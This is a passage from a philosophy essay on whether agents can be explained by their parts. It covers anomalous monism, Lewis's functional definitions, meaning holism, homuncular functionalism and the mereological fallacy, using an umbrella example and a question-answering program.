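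He does allow rough generalisations linking minds and brains, which can be good evidence for what will happen next. He accepts that some complicated physical description might happen to fit all and only the people who believe it will rain, but we would have no reason to expect it to fit every new case. He admits that nothing he says about irreducibility "deserves to be called a proof".

Davidson says that the interdependence of attitudes is not enough for his conclusion, because the concepts of physics are interdependent too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, he repeated the point in 1995, noting that all systems of measurement are holistic. His argument therefore depends on the standard of rationality.

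### Why each mental event is still a physical event

Davidson argued that the lack of strict laws linking minds with brains helps show that mental events are physical events. Suppose Ava notices the rain, and this causes her hand to move towards the umbrella. Davidson assumes that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two. This law can't describe the first event as noticing, because there are no strict laws about events described in mental terms. Strict laws belong to physics, he thinks, because physics can be expected to describe a closed system, whereas things outside the mind constantly affect what happens in it. So Ava's noticing must have a physical description that brings it under a physical law. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so Ava's noticing is a physical event.

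The argument relies on the difference between an event and its descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, named after Davidson's position, gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse. That description picks out the cause without explaining the collapse. Similarly, "Ava's noticing the rain" can pick out an event that falls under a law of physics, even though the law does not mention noticing.

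This is token identity without type identity. We can know that Ava's noticing is some physical event without knowing which one. Davidson adds that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental. He still holds that the mental depends on the physical, in that two events exactly alike physically cannot differ mentally.

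In his paper, Davidson assumes without argument that a strict law covers every case of causation. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, attacks a different part of the position, Davidson's claim that one event causes another however we describe them, and not because of any properties they have. Stueber objects that scientists do ask which properties matter. For example, they want to know why a certain bacterium can cause ulcers in the acid of the stomach. He recommends giving up Davidson's position but keeping the claim that our talk of reasons is irreducible, so someone who rejects the argument for identity can still accept the argument about rationality.

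### Defining belief and desire together

The umbrella circle arises only if we define mental terms one at a time. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define them all at once, using a technique from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Lewis uses a detective story to show how several terms can be defined together. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. He never explains who X, Y and Z are, but the guests understand the names from the story, because each name refers to whoever did what the story says. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

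Here is a very small theory of belief and desire to which we can apply the same method:

1. Light from dark clouds reaching the eyes tends to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together tend to make the hand pick up an umbrella, and neither does this without the other.

Now replace "the belief that it will rain" by *x* and "the desire to stay dry" by *y* throughout. The result is a condition that a pair of states may or may not meet, which we can write as T(*x*, *y*):

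Light from dark clouds tends to cause *x*, and a recent soaking tends to cause *y*. Together, *x* and *y* tend to make the hand pick up an umbrella, and neither does this without the other.

The two definitions are then:

A person believes that it will rain if and only if exactly one pair of states (*x*, *y*) satisfies T(*x*, *y*) and the person is in *x*.

A person wants to stay dry if and only if exactly one pair of states (*x*, *y*) satisfies T(*x*, *y*), and the person is in *y*.

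The right-hand sides of the definitions mention clouds, soakings, hands, umbrellas and causes, but no beliefs or desires. The definitions are not circular, because each one refers to the other state only as whatever fills the other place in the pattern.

The theory must be true of exactly one pair of states. If it consisted only of its last clause, any two states that satisfied that clause would also satisfy it in the opposite order, and nothing would make one of them the belief and the other the desire. On Lewis's view, the words would then name nothing, just as "X" would name nobody if the detective's story were equally true of two sets of suspects. The clauses about clouds and soakings prevent this by giving the two states different causes.

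Suppose physiologists find that two brain states, N1 and N2, are the only pair that meets the condition. Then the belief is N1 and the desire is N2. Lewis stresses that this is a deduction and needs no extra assumption made to simplify science. If Ava leaves her umbrella at home while in N1 but not N2, she expects rain but does not want to stay dry. If she leaves it while in N2 but not N1, she wants to stay dry but does not expect rain. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the definitions distinguish them by her internal states. McGregor and colleagues could not have done this, because they considered only how a system responds to its inputs.

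For the full theory, Lewis proposes collecting the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another. Not all of them need to be true, as long as most are. He allows that different brain states might play the same role in different species, or even in different people. But he writes that "the mental terms stand or fall together", so if nothing in us came close to fitting the platitudes, there would be no beliefs, desires or pains.

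Lewis thus accepts that mental terms depend on each other for their meaning but still defends reduction. His premise that they get their meaning from shared platitudes is less secure. He says that nobody invented a theory of mental states to explain behaviour, but he adopts the working hypothesis that our words mean what they would mean if someone had. His evidence is that many of the platitudes seem true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible.

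### Whether behaviourists can use the method

Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can use the method too, though most philosophers thought only functionalists could. Functionalists define mental states by what they do in a system that includes other internal states. But dispositions usually have causal bases. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and a person tends to fall asleep when tired because of states in parts of the body. These bases can interfere with each other, as when too much coffee keeps a tired person awake. A behaviourist can therefore let *x* and *y* stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave.

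Schlosser uses pain as an example. He describes three internal states. The first tends to follow damage to the body and to cause wincing, moaning and the other two states, which play the roles of a desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it. A person in the first state is in pain. Schlosser says the three states don't have to represent anything, and he thinks the real difference between behaviourists and functionalists is the refusal to appeal to internal representations.

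He thinks this refusal is what defeats behaviourism. Someone may intend to move to another town without having thought about how. No particular kind of behaviour corresponds to moving to another town, and the person has no beliefs yet about which steps to take, so defining beliefs and intentions together doesn't help. Even if the person is disposed to start looking at maps and advertisements, as a behaviourist might answer, many other intentions could have the same effect, and we would still need to explain what makes this one about moving. Similarly, the toy theory gives the belief that it will rain its own role, but doesn't explain how Ava could have a million other beliefs, including some that nobody has had before.

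### How many other beliefs a belief requires

The umbrella circle shows that beliefs depend on desires. A further claim is that the content of one belief depends on the contents of others. On this view, Ava could not believe it will rain if she had no beliefs about water, weather or the sky. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that she needs all of her other beliefs to believe it will rain.

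In *Reflections on Holism*, LePore distinguishes atomic, anatomic and holistic properties. Roughly, a thing can have an atomic property even if nothing else has it, an anatomic property only if at least one other thing has it, and a holistic property only if a great many other things have it. Being a sibling is anatomic, since nobody can be a sibling alone, but two siblings are enough. The belief that it will rain might require some other beliefs but not thousands. No particular one of them might be necessary, just as a choir needs several singers but can do without any one of them.

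The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the general form of an argument that Jerry Fodor and LePore examined in a 1992 book. Some of the inferences we make with a word are part of its meaning; if some are, then all are; so all of them are. The second premise is plausible only if there is no principled way to choose which inferences count. One might say that "rain is water" belongs to the meaning of "rain" and that "rain ruins picnics" does not, but this relies on the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and all others, which Quine had famously attacked. Fodor and LePore took the threat of holism as a reason not to accept the first premise, and preferred atomism.

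There are several ways to resist the conclusion that changing any one inference changes a meaning. *Meaning Holism* reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about the analytic/synthetic distinction than Quine was. *Holophobia* argues that a weaker distinction is enough, based on what a thinker treats as if it were analytic. Even if every inference helps to fix a meaning, a change in one of them need not change the meaning. Similarly, every exam answer helps to determine whether a student passes, yet most students could get one more answer wrong and still pass. To show that meaning doesn't work this way, a holist needs a positive account of how use determines meaning.

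If every belief affected the content of every other, Ava would no longer mean the same by "dog" once she stopped believing that dogs are good pets, so there would be no single claim about which she had changed her mind. The generalisation that thirsty people drink the water they believe to be in front of them would apply to almost nobody, because no two people would share the belief. This would be a problem for any psychology, reductive or not. Many holists reply that contents need only be similar, not identical. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) says that holism has these problems in principle but can avoid them in practice.

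Atomism also has difficulty explaining error. Chisholm discussed Carnap's proposal that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". The fox then meets the condition for "Hund", so we have to say that Karl made no mistake. We could fix this case by counting only the things Karl applies the word to more often than not, but if this was the only fox he ever met, it would then not count as a "Fuchs". We could account for the mistake by saying that Karl believed the fox was a dog, but belief is what we were trying to explain. Later atomists have proposed several ways to separate correct uses of a word from errors, but they disagree on which is best.

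Lewis's method doesn't require the extreme form of holism. His definitions draw on platitudes that everyone shares, not on all of one person's beliefs, so Ava can change her mind about dogs without changing what belief is.

### Whether anyone can write rationality down

Because there are endlessly many possible beliefs, Lewis suggests treating belief as one state that relates a person to many propositions, much as temperature relates an object to numbers. The platitudes then have to be general. One might be that a person who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about tends to take that action. This is also a basic principle of practical rationality, so the theory Lewis wants to turn into a definition already includes part of Davidson's standard. Lewis's method works for the whole mind only if somebody can state enough of the rest of that standard.

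Davidson doubted that we could ever settle on a fixed scheme for working out what people believe and want. People tend to believe what they see and what follows from their other beliefs. When Ava watches a magician make a coin vanish, these tendencies conflict, and we decide what she believes by considering what else we know about her. Davidson thought we have to stay ready to revise the whole interpretation as evidence comes in, guided by what makes the best overall sense of the person. A fixed scheme would have to be right for all possible evidence, and we are never in a position to choose such a scheme.

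But Lewis needs less than this. His platitudes state only what people tend to do, so they can have exceptions and conflict in particular cases. He could also accept Davidson's verdict on the morning when Ava is in the brain state for rain but packs her sunglasses. If the state does not play its usual role in her that day, it is not the belief that it will rain. A definition by role is therefore possible without exceptionless laws about brain states, provided we can specify the role without mental words.

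*Mental Anomalism* observes that the failures of past definitions don't show that every definition must fail. Without some deeper reason, nothing stops a reductionist from offering a detailed definition and challenging critics to find a counterexample. Jaegwon Kim tried to supply the reason on Davidson's behalf. Let M1 be believing both that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet, and let M2 be believing that the streets are wet. On Kim's reading, it is a necessary truth that anyone in M1 is in M2. Suppose strict laws linked M1 with a brain state P1, and M2 with a brain state P2:

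P1 ↔ M1, M1 → M2, M2 ↔ P2; therefore P1 → P2.

We would then have derived a contingent law about brain states from a necessary principle of reason. Kim concludes that we must reject the laws linking minds and brains. But the encyclopedia entry points out that we could equally well give up the step from M1 to M2, since people do not always draw the conclusions they ought to, and Davidson himself denies that there are strict laws of thought.

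Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that Davidson's case depends on conflating different understandings of the ideal of rationality, and that no consistent understanding supports his argument. Davidson does seem to face a dilemma. If the ideal consists only of elementary logic and taking the means to one's ends, someone could write it down and include it in Lewis's theory. If it includes everything we would count as a good reason, nobody has come close to writing it down, but real people also fall well short of it, and it is less clear why having a mind should depend on it.

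Human interpreters also have finite brains, so they use some finite process to judge what Ava believes about the coin. This makes it harder to argue that no physical account could capture our standards for interpretation. But it doesn't show that anyone could state the process as a list of platitudes, and Davidson could reply that our standards change as we use them.

Holism therefore rules out reducing beliefs and desires one at a time, but philosophers still dispute whether the whole set can be reduced together. Even Davidson's answer leaves room for explaining an agent by its parts. He denied that physical science can explain mental events as a class, but held that it can explain particular ones once we know which physical events they are.

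## Explaining intelligence by teams of simpler agents

The most direct proposal for explaining an agent by its parts is to treat it as a team of simpler agents, each made up of still simpler ones, down to parts with no mind at all. The philosopher William Lycan called this homuncular functionalism.

### The viewer inside the viewer

Suppose Ava sees a bus coming, and someone explains this by saying that her eyes send a picture to a screen in her head, where a little man watches it. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, reports that Descartes already warned against this idea. The trouble with it comes out if we state its assumptions:

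1. Whenever anyone sees something, it is because a viewer inside them sees a picture of it.
2. The inner viewer sees in the same way as the person does.
3. So the inner viewer sees only because a further viewer inside it sees a picture, and so on without end.

No head has room for an endless series of viewers. We could end the series by saying that the fifth viewer sees without help, but then premise 1 is false, and perhaps Ava can see without help too. Either way, our explanation of seeing still includes seeing. Principia Cybernetica Web compares this to a cake recipe that has cake as an ingredient. The same problem arises if we explain how Ava understands a sentence by saying that an inner reader understands it.

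Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* quotes Dennett's statement of the regress, in which the little man uses "the full powers of human vision". Without that assumption (premise 2), the regress doesn't start. A little man who could do only part of what Ava does might need a more limited helper, or none.

The psychologist Fred Attneave argued at the start of the 1960s that the homunculus regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". He thought homunculi could even sit inside one another without harm, provided each had some functions that the next smaller one lacked.

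In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagined a little man who ties our shoes by following a pamphlet called "Tying One's Shoes". One could object that the little man must already be able to follow instructions. Fodor answered that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man is "a representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for faculties that nobody can yet describe.

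Fodor held that people who speak Latin well do the same thing as people who speak it badly, only better. If speaking it well required different instructions, then following those well would require a further set, and so on. The little man in his account therefore has no pamphlet called "Being Intelligent" in his library, and a theorist doesn't need to add a part whose job is to make the other parts' work intelligent.

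In the 1970s Dennett turned this answer into a general method. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three conditions that the method imposes. The parts, or homunculi, must have different tasks from the whole, so that they do not, in Lycan's words, "simply parrot the intelligent capacities being explained". Their tasks must also be simpler. The theorist must then repeat the analysis until the remaining tasks need no intelligence, which Dennett called discharging the homunculi. The second condition is not enough without the third, because tasks could keep getting simpler forever and still need a little intelligence, just as the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reaches zero.

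### From a question to a comparison

Dennett's example was a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. Dennett (2008) recalls in *Competition in the brain* that the programmer first divides the computer into "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", then divides each of these. The division can stop at parts that need "only the intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers".

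For example, a program at the reception desk answers typed questions about the delivery robot's work. A visitor types "Did Room 12 or Room 14 get more parcels in May?" and the program replies "Room 12".

At the top level, we say that the program understands the question and knows where the parcels went. These words describe what the program has to achieve. They also group a question such as "Who had the most deliveries in May, 12 or 14?" with other inputs that look different. But they don't explain how the program achieves this.

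One level down, the program is a team of four. A reader recognises what the visitor is asking and turns it into a request in a fixed form (MORE, 12, 14, MAY). A librarian remembers all the deliveries and finds the ones to rooms 12 and 14 in May. A judge decides which room got more, and a writer tells the visitor the result. "Recognises", "remembers", "decides" and "tells" are still mental words, and they describe each job by what the information is about. They let the programmer check that the team would give the right answer before working out how to build any of its members. Yet no member understands the question; for example, the judge receives no English and the reader has no delivery records.

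The judge, in turn, consists of a counter, a store and a comparer. The counter goes through the list for Room 12, adding one for each delivery, and gets 11. The store remembers this total while the counter goes through the list for Room 14 and gets 9. Then the comparer picks the larger total. "Remembers" now means only that the store keeps a number until another part uses it. "Counts" is still useful because we can use it to identify mistakes, such as adding one twice for the same delivery. But none of these jobs has anything to do with parcels, and the counter would treat a list of biscuits the same way.

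The only mental word left in the description of the comparer is "picks", and it specifies which of two possible outputs is correct. The comparer has no information about what the numbers represent.

An engineer can build the comparer from switches. In binary, 11 is 1011 and 9 is 1001, so two rows of four switches can hold the totals, with "on" for 1 and "off" for 0. The circuit starts at the left and skips each place where the rows match. At the first place where they differ, here the third, it turns on the output wire for the row that has a 1. Each place needs only a component that responds when one input is on and the other is off. The engineer can describe this component by its voltages, without any mental words.

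The judge was the easiest member of the team to break into simpler parts. A reader that looks for words from a list would also be easy to break down, since computers store letters as numbers and can check whether two numbers are equal. But it would handle only a few sentence patterns, so if we used it, our claim that the program understands questions in English would be an exaggeration. The hard part of the method is finding a team of simple parts that together can do everything the whole can. Our success with the judge doesn't show that such a team exists.

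Lycan's own example was a device that recognises faces. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, describes it level by level. An analyser codes the features of the face, and a librarian compares the code with stored ones. The analyser contains a scanner, which contains a light meter, which works by light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan held that purposiveness comes in degrees and decreases at each lower level. He also held that these are levels of physical composition, like cells, molecules and atoms.

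Johnson objects to this last claim. A cell consists of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information is a gene, a segment of DNA, rather than something that consists of one. Similarly, the comparer is the circuit under another description, rather than a team with the circuit as a member. Johnson seems right, so homuncular functionalism relies on reduction by explanation to get from the program to the comparer, and on reduction by identity to get from the comparer to the circuit. This identity need only hold between a particular comparer and its circuit (token identity), since another machine might compare two numbers by putting weights on a balance.

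### What clever homunculi could explain

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, asks what would be wrong with explaining intelligence by parts as clever as the whole. Philosophers often compare such explanations to that of a doctor in Molière, who says that a potion puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. Sober thinks the comparison is bad because the doctor's explanation is true but almost uninformative, while an explanation by clever little men is informative but false. If surgeons found such men in someone's head, connected to the eyes and the muscles, this would explain how that person avoids walking into walls and keeps up a conversation.

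Explanations of this kind are acceptable elsewhere. An animal might be able to digest its food because it has parasites that digest it. This explains why that animal can digest the food, but not what digestion is, because we would still want an account that covers both the animal and the parasites. Similarly, Sober says that a little man looking at images in Sober's head could explain why Sober now sees the page in front of him, but not what seeing is.

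A homuncular functionalist can accept all of this, because the method was always meant to explain what abilities such as seeing and understanding are. Sober concludes that this is why homunculi must be stupid. But his argument changes the status of the conditions. Someone who breaks them makes no logical mistake, and may even give a true explanation of a particular event, but doesn't answer the more general question of what the ability is.

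### Rotating parts and deciding parts

Figdor thinks there is no fallacy to avoid. A planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because the molecules in it vibrate. Nobody finds such explanations circular, or insists that a nucleus only rotates in some weaker sense. She argues that rotation isn't mysterious at any scale because we are familiar with it from spinning tops and ballerinas, and because the equations of angular momentum give us an objective way to tell what is rotating.

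Figdor argues that psychology is now in the same position. We know deciding from our own case, and mathematical models supply the objective standard. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In a typical experiment, people look at an unclear image and press a key to say whether it shows a house or a face. In the model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds.

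A simplified version shows how this works. A tally starts at 0, and each glimpse of the image adds 1 if it suggests a house and subtracts 1 if it suggests a face. Suppose that the image shows a house and each glimpse suggests the right answer with a probability of 0.7. A person who responds as soon as the tally reaches +1 or −1 needs one glimpse and is right 70 per cent of the time. For a person who waits until it reaches +3 or −3, the probability of being right is

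1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)³) ≈ 0.93,

but this takes about 6.4 glimpses on average. The model thus captures the fact that people make more mistakes when they hurry.

Researchers later applied the drift-diffusion model to fruit flies, to see whether a genetic flaw that also occurs in humans affects the flies' decisions. They had to test whether the model fit flies rather than assume it. Figdor thinks scientists could test parts of a brain in the same way. If a group of neurons fits the equations, that would be evidence that the group decides, even though it is part of something else that decides.

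A defender of the method can reply that repetition is allowed but usually explains less. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, treats this as a matter of degree. On his account, an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are compared with the whole's, the more the two differ in type, and the more the organisation of the parts contributes. His example of a poor analysis explains the noise of the circulatory system as the combined noise of its parts. This is true, but the organisation of the parts contributes almost nothing to the explanation. An explanation of Ava's decisions by neurons that also decide might be true and have the same weakness.

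The drift-diffusion model also meets the conditions better than Figdor's use of it suggests. It explains the choice between a house and a face through two tasks, keeping a tally and checking it against a threshold. Both tasks are different from the choice and simpler; checking the tally, for example, only requires picking the larger of two numbers.

Figdor accepts that an explanation is incomplete until we know how the things at each level do what they do. If some of Ava's neurons decide, we would want to know how. Assuming that her brain has finitely many levels of parts, either the smallest things that decide have parts that don't, or deciding is a basic capacity that nothing further explains. Figdor is willing to leave open which is true, since she thinks explaining the mind requires removing the mystery from mental capacities, not removing the capacities. Figdor's argument shows that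 the parts' tasks needn't become simpler at every step, but a reductionist can't leave the question open and still has to arrive at parts with no mind.

### Does the method assume what it should explain?

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett never eliminated the homunculus. He says that a homunculus is by definition as capable as whatever contains it, so making it stupider only redefines the word. He adds that homunculi made of neurons could not be nested, because neurons do not lie inside other neurons.

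The complaint about redefinition is correct but doesn't undermine the method. The method replaces an inner viewer with a team whose members don't see, and it doesn't matter whether we call them homunculi. Teams can also be nested without any member being inside another. Nizami describes an army whose companies contain platoons, although no soldier is inside another. He doubts that nested homunculi could be turned into such an organisation, but Dennett's homunculi were an organisation from the start.

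Nizami's better objection is that even the simplest homunculi do things that people do, because picking the larger number, or answering yes or no, is making a decision. He cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that however simple and numerous the parts are, we must still describe what they do in intentional terms. Another critic he quotes, McMullen, says that the idea of "completely stupid knowers" contradicts itself.

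The comparer at the bottom isn't a knower at all, not even a stupid one. "Picks" was a convenient word for what the circuit does. A description in terms of voltages covers exactly the same cases, so by Bennett's test the mental word adds nothing. It would follow that the whole program knows nothing only if a whole could never have an ability that all its parts lack. But a whole can have such an ability, as in Cummins's example of an assembly line, which can make a product that no worker or machine on it could make alone.

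This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't explain why 1011 represents the number of parcels that went to Room 12 rather than the number of biscuits its occupants ate. The decomposition took for granted that the records are about deliveries, and explained only how the program gets from the records to the right answer. Looking more closely at the comparer won't help, since it would work the same way if the numbers counted biscuits.

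The best reply is that what the records are about depends on how the program is connected to its surroundings. The robot adds an entry for Room 12 when it leaves a parcel there, and people use the program's replies to find out about parcels. For living things, Lycan also appealed to the purposes that natural selection has given their parts. These are facts about history and surroundings, so we shouldn't expect to find them by taking the program apart. But a reductionist then needs a further theory that explains what makes a state about something without taking intentionality for granted. Nizami is right that homuncular functionalism does not supply one.

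### Neurons with interests of their own

Dennett originally expected the analysis to end at neurons, which he thought of as simple switches. In his 2008 essay, he said he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that gain influence in their networks do best. In a computer, by contrast, all the circuits get the power they need, and a scheduler shares out processing time in an orderly queue. Dennett still thought that a machine could replace a neuron, and that neurons are not conscious in any rich sense.

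In a 2013 talk quoted by the website io9, Dennett described the brain as "anarchy with some elements of democracy". He based this partly on how quickly brains reorganise themselves. When Mike Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex that had represented them separately shrank, and other functions could use the space. After he removed the stitches, the areas soon returned to nearly their earlier size. In experiments by Alvaro Pascual-Leone, people wore blindfolds for eight weeks, and their visual cortex began to adapt to touch and to reading Braille. Dennett suggested that idle neurons take on new functions because they would otherwise lose their neuromodulators, chemicals that regulate neural activity, and eventually die.

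A commenter in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, an online discussion of the talk, replies that some load-balancing process could produce the same results without goals. The commenter compares it to a red-black tree, a structure for storing data whose branches even themselves out if one gets much longer than another. The tree's rules only enforce local constraints that have no obvious connection with length, yet it appears to aim at equal branches. Bennett's test would favour this reply if one local rule also covers everything neurons do when they lose their usual work, which is a question for neuroscience.

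The blog Conscious Entities objects that Dennett confuses a neuron's life as a cell with its job of passing on signals. A neuron that put its own growth first would be a cancer cell, and neurons depend heavily on the glial cells that surround and nourish them. The blog also asks how competition between neurons could produce a coherent personality. Dennett answered in the 2013 talk that a well-organised mind is an achievement, and that delusions and obsessions can follow when one alliance of neurons gains control. This doesn't explain how competing neurons usually produce a well-organised mind.

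In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett wrote that neurons are not "the obedient clerks I was imagining them to be". He now placed the parts without motives inside the neuron, such as the motor proteins that move material around the cell. He still held that the analysis ends in parts a machine could replace, so his revision doesn't bring back the regress. But it means that purposes need not decrease with each level down. For example, a comparer wants nothing, but if Dennett is right, a comparer in a brain could consist of neurons that each want something.

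### When the parts do not match the tasks

Gessell and De Brigard (2018) argue in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* that this revision creates a problem for explaining minds by dividing up their tasks. In the 1970s Dennett recommended starting from the abilities of a whole person and working down to elements that biologists would recognise. He thought that working up from neurons was hopeless in practice because there are too many and their interactions are too complex. But he seemed to assume that someone who could do it would arrive at the same hierarchy.

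Their example is memory. Cognitive neuroscientists usually divide remembering into simpler tasks, such as encoding and retrieving information, then design experiments to find the brain mechanisms that act as encoders and retrievers. Other researchers might instead start from the neurons and find a network that predicts whether a property P will be present and then checks whether it is. They may then find a larger network that contains this one and describe its function in the same way. P might matter to the network but not appear in even a detailed analysis of remembering.

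Gessell and De Brigard don't say what P would be, but we can imagine a case. Suppose Ava remembers that she left her umbrella on the bus. On an analysis from above, she encoded the event when it happened and has just retrieved it. Suppose also that the network active on both occasions checks for sudden changes in the scene around her, including changes she never remembers. A scan would show activity while she was encoding, but calling the network an encoder would be misleading.

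The problem would be less serious if neurons were simple switches, because a switch has no function of its own that could conflict with the one we give it. Gessell and De Brigard list several discoveries that count against the switch model. For example, neurons can release chemicals that influence whole circuits, not just their immediate neighbours, and a single neuron seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at once. If neurons' behaviour is complex enough to require the intentional stance, a description of what they do should include what matters to them, which may have little to do with what matters to Ava. Gessell and De Brigard conclude that there may be no clean mapping from mental abilities to neural structures, or there may be many plausible but incompatible ones.

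A defender can reply that a mapping doesn't have to pair each task with one structure. Many networks could do the encoding together, just as the delivery robot's estimate of the lift queue might be spread over several chips. Each network could contribute while checking for some property of its own, as a clerk who works only for the salary can still do part of a bank's accounting.

This reply shows that the method allows for a mismatch between individual parts and tasks, but not that the tasks we posit from above are ever the right ones. The parts of the reception desk program match the tasks because the programmer built them from the plan, whereas nobody built Ava's brain from such a plan. If no combination of networks in her brain does what the encoder is supposed to do, the analysis describes how some machine could remember things, but not how Ava does. Neuroscientists might still explain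 her memory in terms of neurons and their connections. That would be a reduction by explanation, but the stages in between would not be the homunculi that the theorist started with.

### Holism after a successful decomposition

Even if someone decomposed Ava into simpler and simpler parts and found each of them in her brain, attitude holism could still be true. The decomposition might explain how Ava comes to pick up her umbrella, but we would still need to consider what she wants in order to say what she believes about the weather.

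The whole-agent thesis could also survive. The condition that the parts' tasks differ from the whole's even supports the thesis for the ability being analysed. If no part of the program at the reception desk understands the question, only the whole program can understand it. Bennett and Hacker would object to saying that the librarian remembers the deliveries. But if Fodor is right that the little men are temporary stand-ins, theorists can stop using words like "remembers" once they know the mechanism. Figdor's proposal is harder to combine with the thesis, because she thinks some parts of people might really decide.

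The method depends on organisational holism. As Cummins points out, the greater the gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do, the more sophisticated the parts' organisation has to be. Someone who tested the comparer by itself would not discover that it helps answer questions about parcels, and the same component could work in a thermostat, comparing the room's temperature with the dial setting.

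Nizami finds a stronger kind of holism in some writers on emergence, who hold that some properties of a whole cannot be reduced, even in principle, to its parts and the laws that govern them. A complete decomposition would be incompatible with this view. Nizami suggests that deciding, comparing and interpreting emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons. A homuncular functionalist can agree that no single neuron has to do these things, but holds that we can explain how the neurons do them together.

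## Whether a part of an agent can decide or believe

For convenience, we might say that one part of the reception desk program "remembers" the deliveries and another "decides" which room got more. Neuroscientists often talk about brains in the same way. Bennett and Hacker hold that such talk, taken literally, makes no sense and so is neither true nor false. If they are right, nobody could discover that a part of Ava's brain decides or believes, however well they understood how it works.

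### The argument from criteria

According to Bennett and Hacker, we learn to say that someone sees or believes something by learning which behaviour, in which circumstances, justifies saying so. They call such behaviour a criterion. If Ava peers through a hedge and moves closer to get a better view, her behaviour is a criterion for saying that she sees something. This connection between behaviour and seeing is part of what "sees" means. Nobody discovered it by noticing that people who see things tend to move closer, because they would first have needed another way to tell who sees.

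Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The meaning of a psychological predicate depends partly on its behavioural criteria.
2. So it makes sense to apply the predicate only to something that we can intelligibly describe as behaving in those ways.
3. We cannot intelligibly describe a brain, or a part of one, as peering, pointing or answering questions.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, sees, believes or decides.

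Bennett and Hacker's view is not behaviourism, because they deny that pain consists in behaviour. A person can be in pain without showing it. They also accept that some psychological words apply to parts of the body, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

On this view, experiments could not settle whether brains are conscious. Suppose a scanner shows the same pattern in Ava's brain whenever she is conscious. Researchers can find this correlation only if they can already tell when Ava is conscious. Bennett and Hacker argue that if we agreed to call her brain conscious too whenever the pattern appears, this new use of the word would depend on the old one and explain nothing.

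They do allow scientists to extend words by analogy. For example, they say comparing electricity to flowing water led to a testable mathematical theory. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, lists four uses they accept: derived senses, analogies, metaphors and homonyms (unrelated meanings of one word). Their argument therefore shows at most that "Ava's brain decided" is not an ordinary use of "decided". Whether a new use is good depends on what scientists can do with it.

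### Weaker versions of belief

Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has a belief in the full sense. But he thinks research has shown that some parts do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and that the similarity justifies stretching those words to cover what the parts do. He compares these parts to a young child who "sort of" believes her father is a doctor.

Bennett and Hacker accept the example of the child, who meets some of the usual criteria for belief. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office if someone asks where the doctor is. A part of a brain meets none of these criteria. They add that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as brain processes resemble beliefs, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

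Ava's belief that it will rain gives her a reason to take an umbrella. Bennett and Hacker also ask whether a part that sort of believes it will rain has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They give the example of patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one half doesn't know what the other half sees. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut and the different functions of the two halves explain part of the behaviour, and that saying what each half knows adds nothing to the explanation.

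Dennett has a better answer when we can say exactly what a part does, as with the store in the reception desk program. Anyone told that the store "remembers 11" can infer what the comparer will receive, and the inference is valid, not just "sort of" valid. But if "remembers" means only that the store keeps a number, we use the word only for convenience.

### Two dilemmas for the intentional stance

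Balderas Rosas sets out two dilemmas for anyone who takes the intentional stance towards brains. In the dilemma of predication, neuroscientists commit the mereological fallacy if they apply psychological predicates to parts of the brain, but if they don't, they cannot take the stance towards those parts.

The ontological dilemma concerns Dennett's method of gradually replacing psychological descriptions with mechanical ones. If these describe two kinds of thing, the mental and the physical, the method presupposes dualism. If theorists never make the replacement, they only redescribe what they wanted to explain, and the homunculus regress returns.

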